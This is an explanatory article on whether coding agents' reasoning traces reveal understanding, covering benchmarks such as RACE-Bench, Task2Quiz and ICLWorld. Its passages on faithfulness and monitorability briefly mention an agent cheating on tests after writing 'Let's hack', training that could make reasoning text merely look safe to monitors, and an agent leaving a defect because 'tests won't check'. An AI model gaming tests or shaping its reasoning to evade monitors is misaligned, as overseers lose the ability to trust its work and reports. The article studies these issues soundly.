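# Do the reasoning traces of language-model agents show what they understand?

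## Reasoning traces and what counts as understanding

A reasoning trace is the written reasoning that an observer can read when a language model works on a problem. Many current models write at length before they answer. People read this text to check the answer, to look for misbehaviour, or to judge whether the model understood what it was doing. Judging understanding is the least reliable of these uses, because a model can omit something it used or include something that didn't affect the result. In 2026, one group of researchers found that code agents explained the domain concepts in their task (the ideas from its subject that one must grasp to do it properly) in fewer than 2% of the runs studied. The researchers concluded that the models understood those concepts anyway.

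### Agents, logs and layers of text

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when a program called the harness runs it in a loop. The model makes a tool call, which is a request for an action such as opening a file or running a test. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. The harness also supplies the prompts and records the exchange in an agent log, which contains the messages, the tool calls, their results and any reasoning the harness received.

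How much of a model's reasoning an observer can read depends on their access. The fullest record is the chain of thought (CoT), the text a model writes before its answer or next action. A company that serves a closed model can read all of it, but its customers often get a summary instead, usually written by a second model, which may omit a passing remark about a concept. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, can read the full CoT. Agents also address remarks to the user between actions ("Tests pass, now updating the documentation"), and these appear both on the user's screen and in the log. Some logs contain neither the CoT nor these remarks, so researchers who study them have only tool calls and results.

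*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at AI companies, government institutes and universities, makes no recommendation on whether to show users the whole chain of thought. Users could report problems they saw in it, but developers would then have a reason to train the model to write text that looks safe, which would make the text a poorer guide to the model. Evaluators also grade some of an agent's reasoning along with its finished work. *RACE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 528 feature-adding tasks from 12 open-source projects, runs the agent's code and compares its intermediate reasoning with a reference.

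### Relying on a concept, mentioning it, explaining it

Suppose a shop asks an agent to make its payment code retry failed card charges. If a charge goes through but the reply gets lost, a careless retry bills the customer twice. Payment services prevent this with a key that the shop attaches to each request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service treats it as a repeat and takes no more money. Programmers call such a request idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. Correct code creates the key before the retry loop and reuses it for every attempt.

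```
key = new_key()
for attempt in range(3):
    if charge(card, amount, key):
        break
```

The agent's text can stand in four relations to the idea of idempotency.

| Relation | What the agent might write |
|---|---|
| Relies on it | "The charge may have gone through before the timeout, so every retry has to carry the same key." |
| Mentions it | "Next, add the idempotency key." |
| Explains it | "A request is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further." |
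| None of these | "Editing the payments file, then running the tests." |

The relations can overlap, since an explanation usually contains a mention. A keyword search would find the mention and the explanation but miss the reliance, even though reliance is the most closely connected of the three to getting the code right.

The code varies independently of the text. An agent that writes "add the idempotency key" may create the key inside the retry loop, so that each attempt gets a new key and the customer pays twice. An agent that wrote only about editing files may still put the line in the right place.

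### Implicit and explicit understanding

Explicit understanding of a concept is the ability to state or explain it correctly. Implicit understanding is a grasp of the concept that shows in what the model does, whether or not it states the concept. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) compared people with only implicit understanding to people who know their way about their own parish but cannot draw or read a map of it.

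Both terms refer to abilities, but a trace records only one occasion. The agent that placed the key correctly and wrote nothing about it might define idempotency perfectly if asked. Its trace shows that it did not explain idempotency during that run, but doesn't establish that it was unable to.

The literature on language models also uses the terms "explicit" and "implicit", but to distinguish where reasoning steps happen. In *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe reasoning in two stages: the model produces a series of intermediate steps *z* from an input *x*, and then an answer *a* that depends on both *x* and *z*. They call the reasoning explicit if the model emits the steps as text and implicit if the steps stay in its internal states. An agent can therefore reason explicitly for pages about file names and failing tests while its grasp of idempotency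 stays implicit.

### Knowing and telling in people

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the doctrine that an act is intelligent only because the person first considers a rule for it. Considering a rule can itself be done cleverly or stupidly, so the doctrine would require a prior act of considering for each one, and no intelligent act could ever begin. He imagined a chess player who memorises every maxim a stronger player can offer, recites them on demand and still plays badly. A sharp pupil, by contrast, may argue well without having heard of formal logic. Ryle rejected the reply that the pupil knows the logician's formulas "implicitly", since a person could have all the formulas, hidden or not, and still fail to apply them. Implicit understanding as defined above escapes this objection because it consists in the performance and assumes no hidden formula. Polanyi (1962),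 in *Tacit Knowing*, explained why people may be unable to put what they know into words. A cyclist relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole, and may stay upright with an entirely wrong theory of balance. Polanyi also cited experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which were followed by an electric shock. They came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables but picked out the wrong ones when questioned.

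People also give false reasons for their behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson also described an experiment by Norman Maier in which subjects had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Maier casually set one cord swinging, and subjects typically made a pendulum of it within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported the hint, and subjects who had earlier seen a useless hint credited that hint instead. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour from general theories of what would plausibly cause it, and so are right when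 the real cause is plausible. They had picked situations in which they expected people to go wrong, and they admitted that their studies could not show that people are never accurate about the mental processes behind their behaviour.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, answered that many of the bad reports were due to the questions people were asked. In their model, a person can report what is in short-term memory, or what was there and is still retrievable. Thinking aloud draws directly on short-term memory. People asked for their reasons often have to infer an answer, because they never attended to the information requested. Reports can therefore be incomplete because the information never entered short-term memory, because the person did not voice it, or because it had faded by the time of the question. With practice, less of the information enters short-term memory,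 so a novice may be able to report what an expert cannot. Ericsson and Simon compared a practised skill to a compiled program, which runs faster but no longer exposes its intermediate steps. They also gave more weight to a subgoal that someone names unprompted while working than to a "yes" when asked whether they used it.

### What fits in a forward pass

Ericsson and Simon argue that thinking aloud may slow a person slightly but does not change the course of their thinking. A language model is different because the text it writes becomes part of the computation that produces the answer.

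A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token takes one forward pass, a single run through the network's stack of layers. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which every layer gathers information from earlier positions in the text and transforms it with parameters fixed by training. The final layer's output is used to compute a probability for each possible next token. When the agent is about to write the line that creates the key, the layers can combine information about the retry loop and the card charge with what the model learned in training about double billing. This can happen during the forward pass and raise the probability of the right line in the right place, without the word "idempotent" or any other word having to appear first.

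The number of layers is fixed, however, and within a pass information moves only upwards. A result that forms near the top layer can return to the lower layers for more work only if the model writes a token, which enters the next pass at the lowest layer. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe the chain of thought as working memory, and point out that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through it. The code an agent writes and the tool results it reads can serve the same role, because those tokens also go back into the input.

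To decide whether a long row of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones, a model can write the running answer after each digit, so each token needs only one easy update. Without these notes, it has to do the whole count within its fixed stack of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, without written steps, transformers of constant depth and constant numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, those that logic circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. The odd-or-even problem lies outside that class. With *T* written steps, such a transformer can solve anything that a Boolean circuit of *T* gates can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that writing steps adds little power if their number grows with the logarithm of the input's length, while a number proportional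 to the length is enough to recognise every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) accordingly treats output length as a computational resource.

These theorems concern what a model could compute under some setting of its parameters as inputs grow without limit. They do not determine whether a particular coding task fits in a single forward pass, so how much real models can do without writing out their reasoning has to be measured. The theorems do suggest that the absence of written reasoning should be unsurprising when the computation is short, such as applying one familiar concept to one line of code. If an answer would require a derivation of forty dependent steps and none of it appears in the text, the model probably reached the answer another way.

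### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how accurately a trace reports what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour from what the model exposes. A trace can be far from complete or faithful and still be useful to a monitor. For example, if an agent writes "Let's hack" before cheating on a test, a monitor can detect the intent to cheat even if the trace omits much else.

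Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's reasoning might appear in its text. On hard enough tasks, the model must write out its reasoning to succeed. On easier ones, it may only tend to do so, and training can change that tendency. For instance, a penalty on length could lead a model to drop steps. They criticize the usual tests of faithfulness for not separating the two cases and for mostly using simple question answering. When a model can apply a concept within a forward pass, only the tendency leads it to write the concept out. Reasoning models also learn largely from rewards for the final result, which do not encourage them to explain an idea they can use without explaining.

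Researchers can also score the text directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a second language model to score legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains what a reader would need to reach the same output. Neither measures understanding. A payments engineer who reads "reuse the key" will fill in the reason and may not notice that the agent never gave it.

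### Three inferences from a trace

A correct explanation of a concept is good evidence that an agent understands it explicitly, but the explanation may not affect what the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a similar human case, an aspiring golfer who has absorbed books and videos about golf but never held a club. Definitions of idempotency are common in training text, and the task description may include one, so a model can reproduce a definition and then create the idempotency key inside the loop. Correct use in cases where the standard wording gives no help would support the wider conclusion that the model understands the concept.

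The converse inference, from "it did not explain the concept" to "it does not understand it", assumes that a model that understood the concept would have explained it in text the observer can see. That assumption is false if the explanation was in a chain of thought that the provider withheld or summarised away, if the model used the concept only inside a forward pass, or if nothing in the task or the training called for an explanation. People can teach themselves to ski and still be unable to give any useful instruction. A missing explanation becomes informative when someone asks for it directly and the model cannot give it, but even then it is evidence only against explicit understanding.

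The researchers inferred that code agents that succeeded without stating the concept understood it implicitly. But a novice trampolinist can land a difficult somersault at the first attempt by luck, and an agent can also succeed without the concept in other ways. It may have copied the pattern from a refund function in the next file, seen the project's own fix during training, or followed a task description that spelled out where the key goes. The tests may never simulate a lost reply, in which case an agent could pass them without preventing double billing. And if the observer saw only a summary of the reasoning, the success may have rested on an explicit explanation that the summary left out.

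One success is not enough to tell these possibilities apart. The philosopher Katherine Hawley, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ties knowing how to do something to succeeding under a range of altered circumstances, and an experimenter can alter an agent's circumstances. If a customer deliberately orders the same item twice, an agent that understands the idea will give each order its own key and keep that key through the order's retries. If the agent has only learned "same customer, same key", it will reuse the first key for the second order, and the shop will never collect the second payment.

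## Code agents that add features without explaining the concepts involved

Code agents explained domain concepts in fewer than 2% of runs on RACE-Bench, a set of 528 feature-adding tasks. Liu, Liu and colleagues built it because most benchmarks for code agents record only whether the finished code passes its tests (*A Benchmark for Evaluating Repository-Level Code Agents with Intermediate Reasoning*, 2026). An agent can fail by misreading the request, editing the wrong files or leaving out a step, and a failed test does little to show which of these happened. RACE-Bench therefore includes reference reasoning as well as reference code.

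### How RACE-Bench scores reasoning

The tasks come from merged pull requests, which are code changes that the maintainers of 12 popular Python projects accepted. Liu and colleagues began with 14,333 pull requests that changed tests and had a written issue attached. They kept the 2,931 that added a feature, then narrowed these to the 580 for which they could run the tests and confirm that some failed before the change and passed after it. An agent receives the feature request, the project as it was before the change, and the tests that the change made pass. It succeeds if its patch (its set of edits) passes those tests without breaking any that passed before.

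Three harnesses ran the same open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, once on each task. AutoCodeRover has the model do a structured search of the code, then pick a location and write a patch. TraeAgent gives it many rounds to explore and refine. mini-SWE-Agent is a lightweight program that runs the model's shell commands and returns their output.

The reference for each task has five parts: explanations of the domain concepts in the request, a summary of the goal, the files to change, the functions to add or edit, and the steps of the work. The files and functions come from the developers' patch. Liu and colleagues checked whether a file was necessary by removing its changes and rerunning the tests. DeepSeek wrote the other three parts. For the concept explanations and the goal summary, it used the request, the developers' discussion and the project's introductory file, and was told to leave out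 code-level detail. GPT-5.2 audited the 580 references and rejected 52, leaving 528. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 96.

To score a run, DeepSeek first acts as a summariser. It reads the exchange between harness and model and sorts what it finds into the same five parts. DeepSeek then acts as a judge and compares the summary with the reference wherever the comparison depends on meaning. The metric for concepts is called Recall@Concept:

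```
Recall@Concept = reference concepts the agent explained
                 --------------------------------------
                 all concepts in the reference
```

Suppose the reference for the payments task in the previous section listed idempotency, retries and timeouts. An agent that explained only idempotency would score one third. An agent that wrote "add the idempotency key" and put the key in the right place would score zero, because the metric counts only explanations of a concept, not mentions or uses of it. Score@Goal is the judge's mark out of 10 for how well the agent understood what the user wanted.

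### Fifteen explanations in 1,584 runs

| Agent | Runs with a concept explained | Runs solved | Goal score when solved | Goal score when the patch applied but failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeRover | 1 of 528 | 152 | 9.40 | 9.35 |
| TraeAgent | 9 of 528 | 278 | 9.54 | 9.57 |
| mini-SWE-Agent | 5 of 528 | 370 | 9.26 | 9.26 |

In most runs the agent went straight to exploring files or editing code. Every agent still had an average goal score between 9.2 and 9.5. Liu and colleagues reasoned that an agent could not score so high without interpreting the concepts in the request correctly, and concluded that the models understand the concepts internally but rarely explain them. They called this style "execution-first" and attributed it partly to the agents' prompts.

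Later evidence in this section supports the remark about prompts well. The conclusion about understanding depends on what a goal score of nine measures.

### What the goal score measures

The score has almost no relation to success, though a measure of understanding should have some. For mini-SWE-Agent, the average was 9.26 in solved runs and 9.22 in unsolved ones. That gap disappears when patches that could not be applied to the code are excluded, and TraeAgent's failures then score slightly higher than its successes. The score also doesn't rank the agents by ability, since mini-SWE-Agent solved the most tasks but had the lowest average. Liu and colleagues also tried other models on a subset of 100 tasks. With GLM-4.7, mini-SWE-Agent solved 79, and its failed patches averaged 8.2 for the goal. With GPT-5.2, it solved 71, and its failed patches averaged 9.9.

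Liu and colleagues read the flat scores as a sign that agents grasp the goal but go wrong when they turn it into a plan. That may be right, but the scores would look the same if they measured only the ability to restate a request. An agent told that "retried charges must be idempotent" can write that its goal is to make retried charges idempotent without knowing what "idempotent" means. The reference goal is a summary of the same request, so the two will match. The agent also has the tests, which spell out inputs and expected results. The summariser is also given the exchange in which the harness passes the request to the model, so it could state the goal well even if the agent never did.

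A simple control would be to score a paraphrase of the request written by a model that has not read the code. If the paraphrase also scored nine out of ten, we could infer little about the agents' grasp of the concepts from their own nines.

There is independent evidence that models make fewer mistakes about what a task requires than about how code behaves. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 400 runs in which four open-weight models worked on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of larger software tasks. They extracted every checkable claim about the task from the models' chains of thought and had another agent look for evidence for or against each one. That agent refuted 5.5% of the claims about what the task required, 13.5% of those about how the existing code behaved, and 14.7% of those about whether a proposed fix would work.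 Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model can usually find a requirement in the task statement, but has to infer the behaviour of code that it has read only in part.

Another weakness is that DeepSeek does the work, writes the reference, summarises the run and judges the result. If it misunderstands a term in the request, the misunderstanding may affect all four steps without lowering the agent's score. The GPT-5.2 audit should have caught some of these errors in the references, but DeepSeek alone assigns the goal score.

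The low count of explanations is also hard to interpret, because nobody gave these tasks to programmers and counted how many defined the concepts as they worked. DeepSeek, not the developers, wrote the reference explanations, and it was instructed to explain concepts, whereas the agents were instructed to change code. A programmer who has used pytest (a Python testing tool, and one of the 12 projects) for years would hardly define a "fixture" before adding an option to one. Ericsson and Simon's account of practised skills would predict this silence. An agent that explains nothing may therefore resemble an expert as much as someone who doesn't understand the code, and the 2% figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

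### What the patches add

The best evidence for the paper's conclusion is that mini-SWE-Agent solved 70% of the tasks. Each task was to add a real feature, which often required coordinated changes to several files. It is hard to see how a model could do this so often without some understanding of the ideas in the requests.

Other scores in RACE-Bench do differ between successful and failed runs. In its successful runs, mini-SWE-Agent covered 95% of the necessary files, 84% of the necessary functions and 53% of the reference steps. When its patch applied but failed the tests, coverage fell to 75%, 58% and 28%. Averaged over the three agents, step coverage fell by about half. Liu and colleagues call step-level alignment the strongest predictor of success.

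Much of that "reasoning", however, comes from the patch. Whenever an agent produced a patch that applied, Liu and colleagues analysed it in the same way as the developers' patch and added the results to the summary of the agent's reasoning. An agent that edited the right function without mentioning it therefore got credit for identifying it. This is a sensible way to look for implicit understanding, since the code shows choices that the text leaves out. But it means that the link between steps and success partly reflects the unsurprising link between what a patch contains and whether it works. It also makes the five parts hard to compare, because an agent could earn credit for files, functions and steps through its code but had to write an explanation to earn credit for concepts.

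Reading a patch closely can show whether an agent has grasped a concept when a goal summary and test results do not. In one task that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent had to reserve certain "system tags" for privileged users of NodeBB, a program for running internet forums. In its chain of thought, the agent considered whether upper and lower case should matter and settled on "Probably exact". But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case and trims it before storing it, so under the agent's patch an ordinary user who typed LOCKED would get past the check and create the reserved tag "locked". The agent knew that ordinary users must not use these tags and could have stated the goal perfectly, but it had not worked out what reserving a tag involves in a program that rewrites tags. The benchmark's tests did not cover this behaviour, so correcting it made no difference to the test results.

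Passing tests is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the resolved rates suggest. Wang and colleagues describe a patch to the web browser qutebrowser that passed even though it left a new array method visible to a common kind of loop. The model left it that way, reasoning that "tests won't check". According to *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), Sahoo and colleagues found blind retries, missing checks or disordered work in 10.7% of the passing runs they examined. These habits don't prove that an agent lacked understanding, but blind retries can produce working code without it. RACE-Bench makes this easier because agents have the decisive tests from the start and can run their code against them. The original changes are also public and come from widely used projects, so some may have been in the model's training data.

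*SWE-bench Science* (2026) tested agents with and without explicit scientific guidance on 119 tasks from 98 projects in 20 scientific fields. The guidance could raise average scores and save tokens, but it did not automatically produce more exact repairs. Liu and colleagues could take this as support, since a model that already knows the science gains little from reading it again. The result fits the opposite view equally well, that the models could not turn the explanation into correct code. Asking models direct questions about code is a better test, especially if the experimenters alter the code so that memorised answers fail, as Li, Su and Lyu (2026) did in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*.

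### How prompts and harnesses shape the text

An agent writes in the format its harness sets. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), a blog post about the harness, quotes a system prompt that requires each response to contain exactly one block of code with one command, and a section headed THOUGHT. Since each thought must accompany a single command, it will usually be about that command ("I need to see how the cache key is built"), and an explanation of caching would be out of place.

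How much an agent explains also depends on the model. In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues noted that GPT-5.2 often issued commands directly, while other models first explained their reasoning. On the 100-task subset, mini-SWE-Agent solved 71 tasks with each model, but used a median of about 1.9 million tokens per task with DeepSeek and about 254,000 with GPT-5.2. TraeAgent used 78% fewer tokens with GPT-5.2 and solved 77 tasks instead of 52. Writing less in the log did not prevent success. GPT-5.2 may not have reasoned less, though, because companies usually withhold such models' chain of thought, which may have contained the missing explanations.

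Some studies find a good deal of explanation in agent logs. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) labelled 120 logs from three agents, mostly by hand, and classed about 20% of the actions as "Explain". One of the three agents was AutoCodeRover, which explained a domain concept in only one of the 528 RACE-Bench runs. The studies used different models and tasks, but they differ mainly in what they counted as explanation. Bouzenia and Pradel counted any plain-language account of the bug or the fix, so "The comparison fails because both fields have the same counter" would qualify, even though it doesn't explain what a field is.

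Bouzenia and Pradel also checked whether each action matched the thought before it, and more than 96% did for every agent. Mismatches were more common in failed runs. For an agent called RepairAgent, 1 of 10 successful runs contained a mismatch, compared with 12 of 30 failed runs. In one run, RepairAgent set out to refine a plausible fix but submitted an empty one. The right patch was available at the sixth round, but because of this confusion the agent kept working until the thirty-eighth. These logs are therefore fairly good evidence of what an agent is about to do. They contain plans and diagnoses because the harness requires a thought before each action, and that thought influences which action the agent chooses.

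Giving an agent somewhere else to write does not seem to change much. In an experiment described in *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), what agents wrote in a scratchpad tool for intermediate reasoning closely matched what they wrote when they had only a command line. Another tool was meant for tracking competing hypotheses, but the agents rarely had more than one. Such tools don't require any particular content, so an instruction to define each domain term before editing might have a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues ran every agent with its default settings, so their experiment cannot show how many of the missing explanations a single line in the prompt would have produced.

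Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 runs in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, the largest study of agent logs from that year. They chose not to read the reasoning traces and limited their conclusions to observable work, sorting the tool calls into categories such as searching, reading, editing and testing. They compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness with different models and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed on at least two of six measures of working style, such as the number of actions and the share of them spent exploring. When they split a single agent's runs in half, the halves differed that much only 6.4% of the time.

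The harness changed how the same model worked as well. Claude Opus 4.7 used the provided editing tool for 37% of its edits in a generic harness and 92% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Reasoning effort also changed the model's behavior. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised it from lowest to highest for Claude Opus 4.8, the share of runs in which the agent looked over its changes after the last edit rose from 13% to 67%. A reader who saw only the low-effort runs might have concluded that the model did not know to review its work. Similarly, a lack of concept explanations shows only how a model behaved in a particular harness, with a particular prompt and effort setting.

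### What a fuller record contains

RACE-Bench scores only the reasoning that an agent exposes, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. For one of the same model and harness combinations, DeepSeek V3.2 in mini-SWE-Agent, Wang and colleagues saved the model's native chain of thought, which is much longer than the brief thoughts that harnesses usually log. In 100 runs, the model wrote about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per run, containing roughly 135 separate checkable claims about the task.

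Across all four models, the passages that made such claims took up 18.5% of the reasoning. The rest dealt with planning edits, finding files and keeping track of progress. About 44% of the claims described how existing code or its libraries behave. Wang and colleagues give the example of a statement that a parameter in Python's argparse library expects a function that converts a string into a value of the desired type, which is very close to explaining a concept. They used different tasks and did not count concept explanations, so they provide no figure to compare with the five runs in 528. Still, a model whose log contains little explanation may have written a great deal elsewhere about how things work.

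They also tested whether the claims mattered. They traced 127 of the 188 failed runs to at least one false claim in the reasoning. They then replayed each of these runs up to just before submission and told the agent what it had got wrong, one claim at a time. In 162 of 182 replays, the agent fixed the defect connected with the claim, usually by changing only a few lines. This is good evidence that the stated beliefs were connected to the code, although a correction also gives the agent information that would help whatever had caused the mistake.

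The text was a poor guide to success overall. False claims appeared in 97% of the solved runs, which succeeded anyway because the agent noticed the error later or the patch did not depend on it. In 61 of the failed runs, Wang and colleagues found no false claim that explained the failure. One agent correctly listed a function among those to move into a new file, but it deleted the function from the old file without adding it to the new one, and its code did not run. Written claims can reveal a misunderstanding, but correct claims don't guarantee that the agent will act on them. Some information about the work may never appear in the text. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that researchers could read properties of the current program, and of edits still to come, from the models' internal states.

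### Reconstructing reasoning that an agent did not write

Before models with long chains of thought became common, researchers tried to reconstruct a model's unstated reasoning after it had answered. The best-developed attempt is *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024), a system for models that answer without writing out any steps. Asking such a model to explain itself changes the input and may change the answer, so Watson leaves the original agent alone and works from a record of the agent's inputs and outputs.

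A second copy of the model, the surrogate, gets the original prompt and answer and writes reasoning that could connect them. Some models can do this directly because they were trained to fill in the middle of a text from its beginning and end. With other models, the surrogate reasons towards its own answer, and Watson discards every attempt that reaches a different answer from the original. Either way, Watson collects at least ten lines of reasoning.

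Watson then checks each line of reasoning against the prompt. It removes one part of the prompt at a time, runs the original model again and measures how much the probabilities of the output tokens change. The larger the change, the more influential the part. A judge model is given the ten most influential parts and the ten least influential, and rejects any line of reasoning that neglects the most influential parts or dwells on the least influential. Another model condenses the remaining lines of reasoning into one account.

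Rombaut and colleagues applied this to AutoCodeRover's failures. In one, AutoCodeRover had to fix how the web framework Django compares fields from different models (Django's term for its data types). The reconstructed reasoning kept returning to a test file that contained similar classes. After a developer added a hint that the fix was not in any test file, AutoCodeRover found the right place on its next attempt. Its output alone would have suggested the same hint, because it had already proposed changes to the test file.

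In a larger comparison, a model wrote hints for the agent, either from the agent's answer alone or from the answer plus Watson's reconstruction. AutoCodeRover located the fault in 71 of 103 cases with hints based on the answer alone and in 75 with hints that also used the reconstruction. Another agent, OpenHands, located it in 33 and 34 of 57 cases, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the reconstructions added little information beyond what was already in the answers.

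Rombaut and colleagues also compared Watson's reconstructions with reasoning that a model had written itself. They put 374 quiz questions to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model with a thinking mode that can be switched on and off. They kept the reasoning the model wrote with thinking on, and had Watson reconstruct the reasoning behind the bare answers it gave with thinking off. The two runs gave the same answer to 307 questions, and a judge found the reasoning equivalent for 212 of those and different for the other 95. Rombaut and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction may be the truer account when the two differ, because a model's own reasoning is not always faithful. If so, the comparison can hardly count against Watson, since agreement supports it and disagreement can be blamed on the model's own reasoning. More fundamentally, the written reasoning and the bare answer come from different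 runs, so neither the written reasoning nor the reconstruction is a record of how the model reached the bare answer.

A surrogate that already has the answer will usually produce reasoning that leads to it. In one example, the original model chose the wrong answer to a question about merchants' offers in contract law, and Watson went through the options in turn and argued fluently for that answer. The original model may have weighed the options in this way, or it may have picked the phrase that most often appears near the words in the question. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects similarly attributed their choice of stockings to reasons that would make sense of it, rather than to position.

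Watson's removal of pieces of the prompt does provide evidence about the original run. If deleting the sentence about idempotency from a request leads an agent to move the key inside the retry loop, the sentence was affecting its code. But the explanation Watson builds around that result doesn't show whether the original agent relied on the concept of idempotency. A surrogate that sees the finished payment code and correctly explains why the key sits outside the loop shows that the model can explain idempotency, which is explicit understanding.

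The steps that Liu and colleagues inferred from patches have the same limitation. An agent that copied the correct pattern from a neighbouring file would submit the same patch as an agent that worked out what happens when a reply is lost, and Liu and colleagues would infer the same reasoning for both.

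## Agents questioned about the world they have acted in

RACE-Bench counted only what agents volunteered. When an agent's log doesn't explain a concept, an experimenter can also ask the agent about it and compare each answer with what the agent did.

| | Acts correctly | Acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers correctly** | Can state the point and acts on it | Can state the point but fails to act on it |
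| **Answers wrongly** | Implicit understanding, or success by another route | No sign of understanding |

An agent with implicit but not explicit understanding would appear in the bottom-left cell. An agent with both belongs in the top-left cell, even if it never mentioned the concept while working. The conclusion drawn from RACE-Bench, that models understand concepts they rarely explain, is compatible with either cell. If the bottom-left cell turned out to be nearly empty, that would suggest that agents that didn't mention a concept could have explained it if asked.

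In experiments that the psychologist A. S. Reber began in the late 1960s, subjects saw strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar, then judged whether new strings followed the grammar. They did better than chance but could not state the rules. The survey *Unconscious knowledge* cites one such experiment in which people who said they were guessing were right 65% of the time.

### Task2Quiz

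In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) questioned agents about text adventures the agents had just played. In these games, the agent reads a description of its surroundings and types a command, such as one to open a chest. A program generates each game, so it has a complete list of the facts, including how the rooms connect, where each object is and which key fits which lock. It locks some doors and containers and adds useless keys and objects as distractions. The 30 games range in size from three to twenty rooms.

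An agent told only to fetch an apple might see very little of the game. The program therefore generates a task for every room and object the agent could reach, then repeatedly selects the task whose solution covers the most of the game not covered by earlier selections. This gives 224 tasks in all.

The program also turns the facts into 1,967 quiz questions. If the apple is in the kitchen, for example, the agent may be asked where the apple is or whether it is in the kitchen. Other questions cover how rooms connect, the direction from one room to another, which key fits a lock, and properties such as whether a box is locked. The program checks the agent's log before marking the answers. If the agent never entered the kitchen, the correct answer about the apple becomes "non-answerable", so the agent isn't marked down for not knowing a fact it had no chance to observe.

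```
Task Success Rate               = tasks completed / tasks set
Environment Understanding Score = correct answers / questions asked
```

Four models played with their full history in the input:

| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

The model that completed the fewest tasks did best on the quiz, and the one that completed the most did worst. Liu, Yuan and colleagues also ran the three open-weight models with memory systems (Mem0, LangMem and A-MEM), which store extracts from the history and retrieve them when needed. Qwen3-32B with A-MEM completed only 18.3% of the tasks but got the highest quiz score of any combination, 60.3%. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the small games and far fewer in the larger, harder ones, while its quiz score changed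 much less. Liu, Yuan and colleagues concluded that completing tasks in a world is different from knowing about it.

Some of this difference is due to the "non-answerable" rule. An agent that never left the first room could score close to full marks by answering "non-answerable" to almost every question, without completing anything. Qwen3-32B's results seem partly to reflect this. It led the other models widely on connections between rooms (70%, against 52–59%) and more narrowly on directions (59%, against 46–53%). Liu, Yuan and colleagues found that agents often scored on both types of question by answering "non-answerable". On the location of objects, where agents had usually seen the evidence, DeepSeek scored higher than Qwen3-32B (68%, against 63%). It is useful for an agent to recognise what it has not seen, but that is different from knowing the layout of the game.

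All the models did badly on properties such as whether a box is locked, which an agent can discover only by trying the box. Liu, Yuan and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration, because agents tend to finish a task in as few steps as possible. That can't be the whole explanation, since agents lose no marks for not knowing about things they did not try. The models must also have made claims about boxes they had not tried, or misreported boxes they had tried.

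The two scores cannot fill in the two-by-two table, because they are averages over different things. A task may depend on one key and one door, while the quiz covers the whole game. An agent that fetches the apple and then gives the wrong direction from the pantry to the study has not shown implicit understanding of where the study is, because it didn't need to know that to fetch the apple.

### ICLWorld

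In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents about the new rule that each task required. The benchmark has 110 tasks on a computer and 50 with a simulated two-armed robot. Each task has one goal and three alternative rules for reaching it. In one task, the agent rewrites notification drafts for three customers. The first rule is to capitalize the start of every word, the second is to capitalize only the first letter, and the third is to capitalize everything except the first letter. The agent gets one of the rules, either as text or as a video of a person applying it without stating it.

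The rules are arbitrary, so an agent can hardly succeed without learning them. When Liu, Li and colleagues gave three models only the goals, none succeeded in more than about 8% of the computer tasks, and all three failed every robot task. The few successes were guesses that happened to match the rule.

The same three models then learned the rules from video for 54 tasks, under all three versions, for a total of 162 cases per model. After the agent had watched the video and before its first action, the experimenters split the session into two branches. They asked a multiple-choice question about the rule in one branch and had the agent carry out the task in the other, where it saw neither the question nor its answer.

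The published percentages for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the three, correspond to these counts:

| | Computer (111 cases) | Robot (51 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the rule | 108 (97.3%) | 50 (98.0%) |
| Completed the task under the rule | 64 (57.7%) | 10 (19.6%) |
| Could have succeeded after a wrong answer | 3 at most | 1 at most |

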